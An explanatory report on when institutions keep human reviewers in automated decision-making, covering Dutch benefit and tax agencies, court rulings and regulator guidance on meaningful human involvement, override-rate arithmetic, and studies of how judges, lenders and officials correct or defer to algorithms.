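# When institutions keep human decision-makers in automated decision-making

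## What an automated decision is and where people take part

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person or a firm. Benefit agencies use it to grant and refuse payments, banks to approve credit, and employers to sift job applications. The software does not have to use artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes both programs that follow predefined rules and programs that learn from data.

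Agencies also use software that only helps an official to decide, which is usually called decision support. Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, a decision is automated if data processing concludes the matter and no natural person reviews and approves it, according to *Instructions and support* from Työmarkkinatori, the state job-market service. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) therefore does not count a process as automated decision-making when its system drafts a decision for an officer. The EDPS is less sure that an officer's signature is enough, since an officer who accepts a draft because a computer produced it has in effect left the decision to the computer. How much an officer must do for the involvement to be meaningful is a separate and difficult question.

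### One claim in six stages

Child benefit in the Netherlands shows where people and software can each take part in a decision. Parents of children under 18 are entitled to it, and just under two million people claimed it in 2014. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) follows a claim through the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit.

People write the rules for deciding the claim long before the child is born. Parliament passes a statute, and lawyers and system designers turn it into code, choosing a definition wherever the statute is vague. Software does little more at this stage than store the resulting rules and apply them the same way every time. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register dates the Bank's system to 1990. Decades of additions have made such rules hard to find again. Zouridis and colleagues report that even IT experts could not separate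 them from the administrative process around them.

The next step is to establish the facts. A municipality registers the birth, the data pass automatically to the Bank, and the Bank's software prepares an application. The parents check it and, in a standard case, do nothing more. An official steps in only when the registers lack the necessary data, as they often do when a child is born abroad. The Bank relies on the parents to notice mistakes, but the procedure for correcting a record does not always work well.

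In 2014, software made the first decision in 77% of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a claim as possible fraud or because the family had ties to another country and data were missing. Software did this sorting too, so officials saw only the claims it set aside. Agencies also automate refusals. The automated decisions listed by Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, include denying social assistance to an applicant who has not sent in bank statements.

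Before a decision goes out, a person can read it and stop it. Dutch municipal social services used to send caseworkers' decisions to a member of the legal staff for this check (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*). Software can also run checks at this point. In the EDPS's example of a well-designed welfare system, it compares the income an applicant declares with the income on record and passes conflicting claims to an official. But designers have to build that handover, and a system without one may go on deciding cases it cannot handle. In the Bank's standard case, the software makes the decision and carries it out without pausing for a person to review it.

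Parents who disagree with a decision can lodge an objection, and then go to court. Dutch agencies have a legal duty to consider objections. At appeal, an official can consider circumstances that the form had no field for. Software can recalculate the award once a person has corrected the facts, but the older Dutch systems did this badly. Most had trouble backdating a correction. When an agency withdrew a decision that the system stored as a code, staff could sometimes only attach a note to the wrong entry.

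The last stage is monitoring the system as a whole. Software can count decisions and search them for patterns, but people have to judge which patterns are faults and change the rules. A mistake at the Bank can lead to another at the agency that pays a means-tested supplement, because the Bank sends its decision there and the agency's computers start preparing an application from it.

### In the loop, on the loop, or on request

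An agency that wants a person somewhere in this sequence has three main options. With a *human in the loop*, a person must act before each decision takes effect, so the parents receive nothing until an official has approved their award. With a *human on the loop*, the award goes out at once, but an official monitors the decisions and can step in if, for instance, refusals in one town suddenly double. Under *review on request*, an official opens the file only if the parents ask for a review.

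The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines the first two similarly, except that "on the loop" also covers intervention while people are designing the system. The Commission said that putting a person into every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and a system with two million claimants is a clear example. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention after a solely automated decision (one in which no person has a real part) that has legal or similarly serious effects. Finnish practice also relies on review on request. Varma, a pension insurer, automates decisions on old-age pensions on condition that the applicant can demand a correction.

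One agency can combine these positions. At the Dutch Social Insurance Bank, officials decide the difficult claims and review the others only on request. Review on request depends on somebody noticing a problem first. When a child turns 6 or 12, the child benefit changes automatically, and the parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

### From the street to the system

Dutch officials once handled such claims from beginning to end. In 1980, the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees like these, who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion, the legal room to choose between outcomes based on the individual case. He argued that their choices, taken together, are the policy that citizens experience. Bovens and Zouridis described how computers displaced such officials in two Dutch agencies.

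In the old student grants office, officials knew many applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how their studies were going. They also gave women smaller grants because they assumed women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide the student needed no grant. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an officer did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. A detailed new statute in 1986 removed the officer from the process. Clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later, applicants began to enter their own data, and the clerks started to disappear too.

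Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a speeding driver in the Netherlands faced a police officer, who might let the driver off with a warning, and then possibly a prosecutor and a judge. The country then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and fixed the fines. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central agency's computers sent out the penalties. The first official to consider a driver's situation was now the prosecutor, on appeal, and the prosecutor could take fewer circumstances into account than before. For example, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing no longer had a chance of a lower fine.

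Bovens and Zouridis distinguished three types of agency along this path.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of computers | Recording data | Assessing cases | Running the whole process |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

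They thought the new agencies had come close to perfecting the even application of law, since software cannot look out of the window to see which applicants came by car. They suspected that the screen-level office was the worst of the three. A study they cite, by Groothuis and Svensson, found most errors where an expert system covered only part of a decision and officials trusted it too much. They worried about the system-level agency's rigidity and about the power of the people who built its systems.

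In their 2020 revision, Zouridis and colleagues kept the thesis but added more participants. Agencies now formed chains, each relying on data that another had produced. Small teams of software developers had replaced some of the large IT projects; the traffic-fine agency housed one such team in a separate building and let it propose its own improvements. Data analysts now looked for patterns that might reveal fraud or show which debts were worth pursuing. They made weaker claims about schools, courts and social work, and even in taxation the change was uneven. Computers decided about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns each year, while officials still assessed many small and medium-sized businesses.

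### Where the discretion goes

When an agency removes its caseworkers, discretion passes to the people who design its system. Statutes leave some terms open, and someone must decide what those terms mean before a program can apply them. In a system-level bureaucracy, that decision falls to a designer who never meets a claimant. The student grants system, for example, used a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. A caseworker who made the same mistake would have misjudged only their own files.

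The claim that discretion passes to system designers needs some qualification. Ministers and senior managers still hold the formal power to approve what designers propose. Some hidden discretion also stays at the front line. Jorna and Wagenaar found in 2007 that operational staff in automated Dutch agencies still had room to interpret, and officials who enter data can influence the result by how they enter it. The power to interpret a rule passes to designers, or to legislators who write more detailed statutes, but the power to make an exception in a single case, such as for a driver where a sign was missing, may disappear altogether. Bovens and Zouridis wanted hardship clauses to restore it.

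### Rules, scores and agents

The Dutch agencies mostly used software that follows fixed rules, and other kinds of software leave people different work. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five classes, which this report reduces to fixed rules, scores learned from data, and agents built on language models.

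In systems with fixed rules, people write the logic and deal with the cases it handles badly. They also have to examine the results, because they cannot find every fault by reading the code. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment. The rule does not mention sex, but it may work against women who have taken maternity leave.

A learned score comes from patterns in past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a statistical model trained on old child-welfare records. People still have to decide what to do when a family scores 17, and to weigh whatever the records left out. Experts can read this model's coefficients, but they cannot read a large neural network in the same way and have to test its behaviour from outside. In a benefit claim,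 a learned score is most likely to be used to flag possible fraud. The Dutch tax authority used fixed risk rules to select which returns went to officials, and had announced that data analysis would replace those rules.

The older account fits agents less well. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can respond to written instructions, and an agent is a language model that can use files and other tools to take a series of steps on its own. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) notes that earlier automation moved discretion into system design, whereas an agent with a loose instruction exercises discretion itself, without a caseworker's professional norms or local knowledge. The study placed ten models in four simulated public-service offices. Given open-ended instructions, the agents read the office records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or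 set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked for a summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half. *Street-Level AI* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf language models, asked to prioritise homeless people for help, matched neither the official points systems nor the judgement of experienced caseworkers. Both tests used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the shift in who makes the choices does not depend on them. With an agent, people have to set the limits of the task beforehand and monitor the work as it happens, since there may be no single output to approve.

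Agents may also affect the claims that fixed-rule systems left to officials. The Social Insurance Bank kept officials for births abroad because the data were missing, or because putting the law into code was too complicated or too expensive. An agent that could read a foreign birth certificate would weaken that reason for keeping an official, but it would not show that the official should go. Technical limits were only part of the explanation, because law and organisation also mattered. Bovens and Zouridis thought automation went furthest where statutes had an if-then form, where one central office handled very many similar cases, and where lawyers and system designers had the backing of managers who wanted efficiency. The question, then, is which pressures decide the stage at which a person remains, and which prevail when cost, speed, legal duty and the need for someone to answer for the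 result conflict.

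## The difference between deciding and signing off

An official's signature on an automated refusal does not show whether the official decided the case. If the official did decide it, lawyers call the official's part *meaningful human involvement*. The EU and UK rules restricting solely automated decisions do not apply to decisions with such involvement. Institutions therefore have a legal reason to keep a reviewer, and a reason to exaggerate what the reviewer does.

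### Four conditions

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority to change the result, access to the relevant information, enough time, and the competence to judge the case. Suppose software proposes stopping a family's benefit because a bank record suggests undeclared wages, and an official must approve the proposal. If the official lacks any of these four conditions, the approval is a nominal review, which exists on paper but cannot change the outcome.

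Without authority, the official may discover that the "wages" were a loan from a relative and still have to let the payment stop. Ofqual's External Advisory Group was in this position in 2020, when the exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades. The group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the EDPS, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Managers can also take authority away informally. The EDPS warns that reviewers may accept an output because they fear the consequences if they override the system and it later proves right. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, summarised early advice from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that reviewers should be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding the system.

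The official also needs the facts of the case, including any that the software never had, and some account of why the software reached its result. If the screen shows only "high risk", the official can check that the form is complete but has no reason to look at the loan. Data Protection Report mentions that designers can provide a "local" explanation, which estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output, and a confidence score, which indicates the system's level of certainty.

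Officials may lack time even when the other three conditions are met. An official with 200 proposals to approve in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. The bank statements may be one click away, but nobody can read a year of them in two minutes, so the official approves what the software proposes. Reviews at some health insurers reportedly took only seconds, an extreme version of the same problem.

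An official with all the papers and enough time to read them still can't disagree for a good reason without competence. Competence means understanding both the subject, such as what the law counts as income, and the system. If a risk score only ranks families against one another, a caseworker who reads 17 out of 20 as an 85% chance of abuse will defer to a probability that the score doesn't represent.

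Under these conditions a reviewer can disagree with the system, but may not try. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The EDPS reports that officers still made the decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. It calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", a term it takes from the researcher Ben Wagner, and recommends that organisations presume the system is deciding when staff rely heavily on its advice. The four conditions are necessary for a real decision, but to know whether one took place, an outsider also needs evidence of what the reviewer did.

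### What the courts looked for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article has exceptions, but whether it applies depends first on the word "solely". In interpreting that word in 2023, one court considered how much weight a score carried, and another considered what work the reviewers had done.

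The first case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined the method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), rejected that argument.

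The CJEU considered three requirements: there had to be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. As for the effect, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that where a score "plays a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

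The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to avoid. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would escape the rules because it had not made the decision. The lender could not explain the score either, since it generally does not have the details. A bank employee who signs the refusal would also lack those details, and so would not meet the information condition.

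The ruling depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do with a poor score. The judgment sets no percentage, but a lender that approved half of its low-scoring applicants after reading their payslips would have a good argument that the score did not determine the result.

In the other case, Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process that Uber presented to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Fraud-detection software applied dozens of rules, and then two members of Uber's operational risk team took the final step. Internal protocols required them to look at other facts as well as the software's findings. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement.

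The appeal court overturned that finding in April 2023, holding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. Even if the protocols were sound, Uber had to show that the people following them influenced the decisions.

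On the same day, the same court also required Ola, another ride-hailing company, to show that its human oversight was more than a token act. WageIndicator reports that Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision. The drivers had asked about, among other things, a score that Ola used to estimate the probability of fraud. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) points out that the court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, whereas the Austrian regulator had granted one in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that proves its human review was meaningful avoids the restriction on automated decisions and also owes less explanation, even if the algorithm largely determined the decision. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading.

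*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press article, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber. In a separate Dutch collective claim, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human involvement, according to a court document published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary. If the foundation proves this, the court will have no human review to assess.

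### What the regulators ask of a reviewer

UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and leaves the ICO to explain what that means. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* forecast a final version that summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The draft's details may therefore change.

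The ICO asks whether a person has real influence over the decision before it is applied, and the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". A person who simply applies the output does not meet this test. The law firm Slaughter and May quotes the ICO's draft as also requiring the reviewer to be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and adds that ad hoc spot checks are not enough.

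These requirements exclude most of the roles a person can have in an automated process. An official on the loop is not involved in the decisions that go through untouched. Review on request comes too late to change how the original decision was made, although European guidelines that the ICO has quoted still require the reviewer to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The system's designers would also fail the ICO's test, since they do not see individual cases and cannot change the decisions in them.

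The ICO's guidance requires an organisation to identify the right decision before it looks for the person involved in it. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a mistake about the decision makes a mistake about the person more likely. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software rejects 450, and a manager interviews the other 50. The manager is fully involved in the decisions about those 50 people but had no part in rejecting the rest. When the ICO examined automated recruitment, most employers told it that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that many of the tools were making them in practice.

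California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in binding rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. Under this definition, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. These requirements cover competence, information and authority. They don't mention time, though a reviewer would need enough of it to do the analysis.

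The California rules and the SCHUFA judgment could lead to different conclusions about the same bank. Suppose a loan officer reads every file carefully and, in 98 out of 100 cases with a poor credit score, agrees with the score and refuses the loan. The officer would satisfy California's test, which concerns the reviewer's work. A European court might still find that the score determined the result, because it led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court in SCHUFA did not have to decide whether the reason for the agreement matters.

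### An official who has never overruled the system

An official may have had the power to overrule a system for years and never used it. How much an outsider can learn from this depends on how many cases the official has reviewed. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, an official who has reviewed 20 had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors. If the official saw none, the record can't show whether they would have overruled one.

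A record with no overrides is stronger evidence after 1,000 files. Someone who overruled even 0.3% of outputs would have only about a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 without an override, so the official's underlying rate is probably lower than that. If an independent check then found errors in 2% of the outputs, the official would be correcting at most about one error in seven. In practice the software would be deciding, even though the law would still give the official that authority.

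The next step would be to find out which condition had failed. Perhaps the last colleague who overruled the system had to justify it to three managers, or perhaps the screen doesn't show the reasons for each result. But if the independent check also found no errors, the official might be doing the job well and have had nothing to correct.

### A reviewer who looks independently and agrees

A reviewer can agree with an automated system and still make a real decision, just as a doctor's second opinion is useful even when it confirms the first. A reviewer has decided a case if they studied it, could have reached a different result, and would have done so had the facts been different.

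The case of one of the four Uber drivers comes close to this one. Uber interviewed him before closing his account and told him what behaviour had led to the closure. The Amsterdam court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. He lost his account just as the other three did, but Uber could point to a conversation in which he might have changed the result. This is fairly weak evidence, since an interviewer can listen with the decision already made. A stronger record would contain something the software did not supply, such as the driver's explanation and the reason for rejecting it.

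The EDPS defines meaningful oversight differently, as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. A careful reviewer would fail this test on a day when the software made no mistakes, because confirming correct outputs doesn't improve them. The definition suits an organisation asking whether its reviewers are worth keeping, but it is less suitable for deciding who made a particular decision.

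### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the 2010s the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, often ruining them financially. One of its tools was a model that scored applications for risk, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Formally, a person decided each case, and the model only determined which cases that person saw.

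Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that staff received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. An official knew that the model had rated a family as risky but could not tell whether the reason was a gap in the paperwork or something irrelevant. The Dutch data protection authority established that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, and found the use of this indicator discriminatory. According to a survey of privacy law published by Uitgeverij Paris, a Dutch legal publisher, the investigations into the tax administration led to high fines.

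The officials could still examine the application itself, for example by asking for a missing contract or checking the hours of care, but they could not review the selection because they did not know why the application had been selected. They also had little room to respond proportionately to a minor mistake, because for years the tax administration read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit over a small shortfall in their own contribution.

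Better reviewers would not have solved the problem of selection. Suppose one application in ten contains a mistake, whatever the parents' nationality, and a model sends officials 1,000 applications from foreign parents and 100 from Dutch parents. Officials who judge every file perfectly will find 100 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. Each decision is correct, but foreign parents receive ten times as many penalties. The disparity isn't visible in any single file, and only someone who could also see the unselected files would notice it.

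This makes it hard to say whether the affair involved solely automated decisions. The software selected families for investigation, which could itself delay a payment, and staff decided what to do about each one. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score would count as the decision if it nearly always led to a refusal. Checking that would require figures on how often staff cleared the families the model selected.

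### What a low override rate can and cannot show

An institution that wants to defend its reviewers, or a critic who wants to dismiss them, will often cite the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers replace. The rate combines two things: errors that the reviewer corrected and correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly replaces, then

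override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different systems can have the same override rate. In each of the invented examples below, reviewers replace 100 of 10,000 yes-or-no outputs, or 1%.

| | Wrong outputs | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 100 | 95 | 5 | 10 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
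| Very good system, erratic reviewers | 20 | 0 | 100 | 120 |

A low override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are merely signing off or the system is accurate. A high rate doesn't prove that the review is good, because erratic reviewers can also produce one.

To tell these cases apart, an institution has to measure the error rate separately. It can draw a random sample of finished cases and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing either the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include both approvals and refusals. Appeals are a weaker substitute, since many people with a good case never appeal and almost nobody appeals against a payment made by mistake.

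The institution can also test the reviewers by slipping files with known errors into the normal queue and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes those files before they affect a real person. A software fault provides a similar, unplanned test. If an update starts misreading income records and the override rate does not change, the reviewers are probably not reading those records.

Ordinary working records can help explain the result by showing how long reviewers kept each file open, which documents they looked at, whether they ever asked an applicant for more information, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the system. Uber would have needed this kind of evidence in Amsterdam, where it could describe its reviewers' procedure but not show that following it had changed anything.

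## Whether human reviewers correct the system's errors

Policies that require human review assume that reviewers catch the system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) concluded from the research then available that people cannot do this reliably. Testing the assumption requires separate measurements of two terms in the override-rate formula, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct (the *correction rate*, *d*) and the share of right outputs that they override (the *spoiling rate*, *f*).

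Most outputs of a reasonably good system are right, so reviewers have many more chances to spoil than to correct. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is again the share of outputs that are wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be right. The table below follows an imaginary reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of right ones, over 10,000 cases.

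| Share of outputs wrong | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 490 | 610 |

This reviewer prevents 400 wrong decisions with the worst system but adds 410 with the best one. Real reviewers would probably intervene less as a system improved, which would lower both rates. The table also counts every mistake equally, whereas an agency may care more about a wrongful refusal than a wrongful payment.

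### What happens when people can adjust the output

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested human adjustment of estimates with 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Each participant predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, working from nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants chose between an estimate from a statistical model and one from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to submit their chosen estimate unchanged and let the other 184 adjust it first.

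People chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimates unchanged, and about 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them. But their average error was slightly higher when they could make adjustments, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

The participants also adjusted the least accurate estimates less often than the others. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. When they did change one of the worst estimates, they moved it by less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). The test was hard, though, because participants saw the same nine facts as the model, so a profile that led to a bad estimate from the model would probably mislead them too. They also never learned how their earlier predictions had turned out. An official who can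 telephone an applicant is in a better position because they can get information the model lacks.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 other experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

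In one of the pooled studies, people made the AI's results worse on one task and better on another. The study used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time. The second group must therefore have replaced at least four of the AI's right answers with wrong ones in every hundred cases. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so those with the AI must have corrected at least 17 (63%) of its 27 wrong answers per hundred cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

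Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 mostly newer papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed, so many of the models in it are probably older than those an agency could buy in late 2026.

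Giving good software to officials who have been working unaided is likely to improve their decisions on average. But if the software is already more accurate than the officials, adding them to the process will probably lead to worse decisions than the software would make alone, unless they have relevant information that the software lacks.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways, and there is evidence for both. *Automation bias*, following a system's output despite signs that it is wrong, lowers the correction rate. *Algorithm aversion*, ignoring a system after seeing it make mistakes, raises the spoiling rate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) links aversion to people's lack of control over the system and to the system's lack of transparency. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports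 two experiments in which wrong advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements of criminal defendants.

It is less clear that people defer more to software than to a human adviser. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments on this in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. They were told the score had proved 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. About half were told that an algorithm had produced the score, and the rest that human consultants had.

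The second and third studies also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed that teacher.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
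| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

None of the studies found automation bias in the sense of extra deference to an algorithm. The small differences in the first two could easily be due to chance (odds ratios of 0.96 and 1.16, where 1 means no difference). In the third, civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts (odds ratio 0.54).

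The result on stereotypes did not replicate. In the second study, the odds of dismissal were 50% higher for a teacher with a Moroccan name, whether an algorithm or an expert had produced the score. The evidence was fairly weak (*p* = 0.04 one-sided, 0.08 two-sided). In the third study, civil servants were instead less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name (odds ratio 0.57, *p* = 0.02).

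Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal to the childcare benefits affair, which had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks before the third survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the reluctance to follow the algorithm was small enough to be due to chance, which fits this explanation. But the third survey also tested civil servants instead of citizens, so it can't separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of the job.

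These experiments measured deference but could not measure correction, because the teachers were imaginary and had no true quality to check participants' judgments against. If the score was 95% accurate, the large majority who ignored it may have made worse decisions as a result. Participants also had an easier task than reviewers in most offices, because the contradictory evidence was next to the score.

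Judges in real courts show signs of selective adherence. Kentucky introduced a risk tool meant to help more defendants go free before trial. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in release grew, and total releases did not rise in the end. An agency that measured only its overall override rate would have missed this racial difference, so agencies need to calculate correction and spoiling rates for each group.

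### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

Bail decisions provide better evidence than experiments with volunteers, because judges are professionals and some of their mistakes become visible later. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps judges decide which arrested people to release before trial. In one experiment, judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging. They disagreed with the other 30%, far more than one would expect if they simply approved whatever the tool recommended.

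The 70% figure does not show how much the tool influenced the judges, who might have made most of the same decisions without it. To find out, researchers need to give judges the tool in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) develops statistical methods for this and applies them to early data from the first randomised trial of the assessment.

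Judging whether the overrides were right is harder. If a judge releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained, court records show whether that person missed a hearing or was arrested again. But nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released, so a simple count of mistakes omits every needless detention in which the judge overrode the algorithm.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) devised a way to estimate the accuracy of overrides despite this gap and applied it to bail decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges would have done at least as well by picking at random which recommendations to reject.

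The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. *Man and machine* reports that the weaker judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. Both groups had access to information that the algorithm did not use, but only the better judges picked out the useful parts. The study covered 62 judges, so the better group was about six people, and the account of what they did differently is only suggestive.

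Public pressure changes how often judges agree with the tool but does not seem to make them better at using it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared decisions before and after competitive elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

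### Lenders who can move the score

Lenders have an advantage over judges because they find out fairly soon whether the customers they approve pay. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies credit scores to a large group of lenders, who use them to make monthly credit decisions. The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider in the company's software that let them build their own judgement into the score.

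Those lenders moved further from the credit limits that the model recommended, and these changes were followed by bigger orders and larger falls in late payment. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that this was because the lenders had information about their customers that the model lacked, since the extra changes were concentrated on newer customers, about whom lenders had had little time to learn. The changes also seemed to be larger for publicly traded borrowers than for private ones, although a lender's own knowledge should matter more for a private firm. Perhaps the slider simply made lenders look more closely, which could help even those with no special knowledge.

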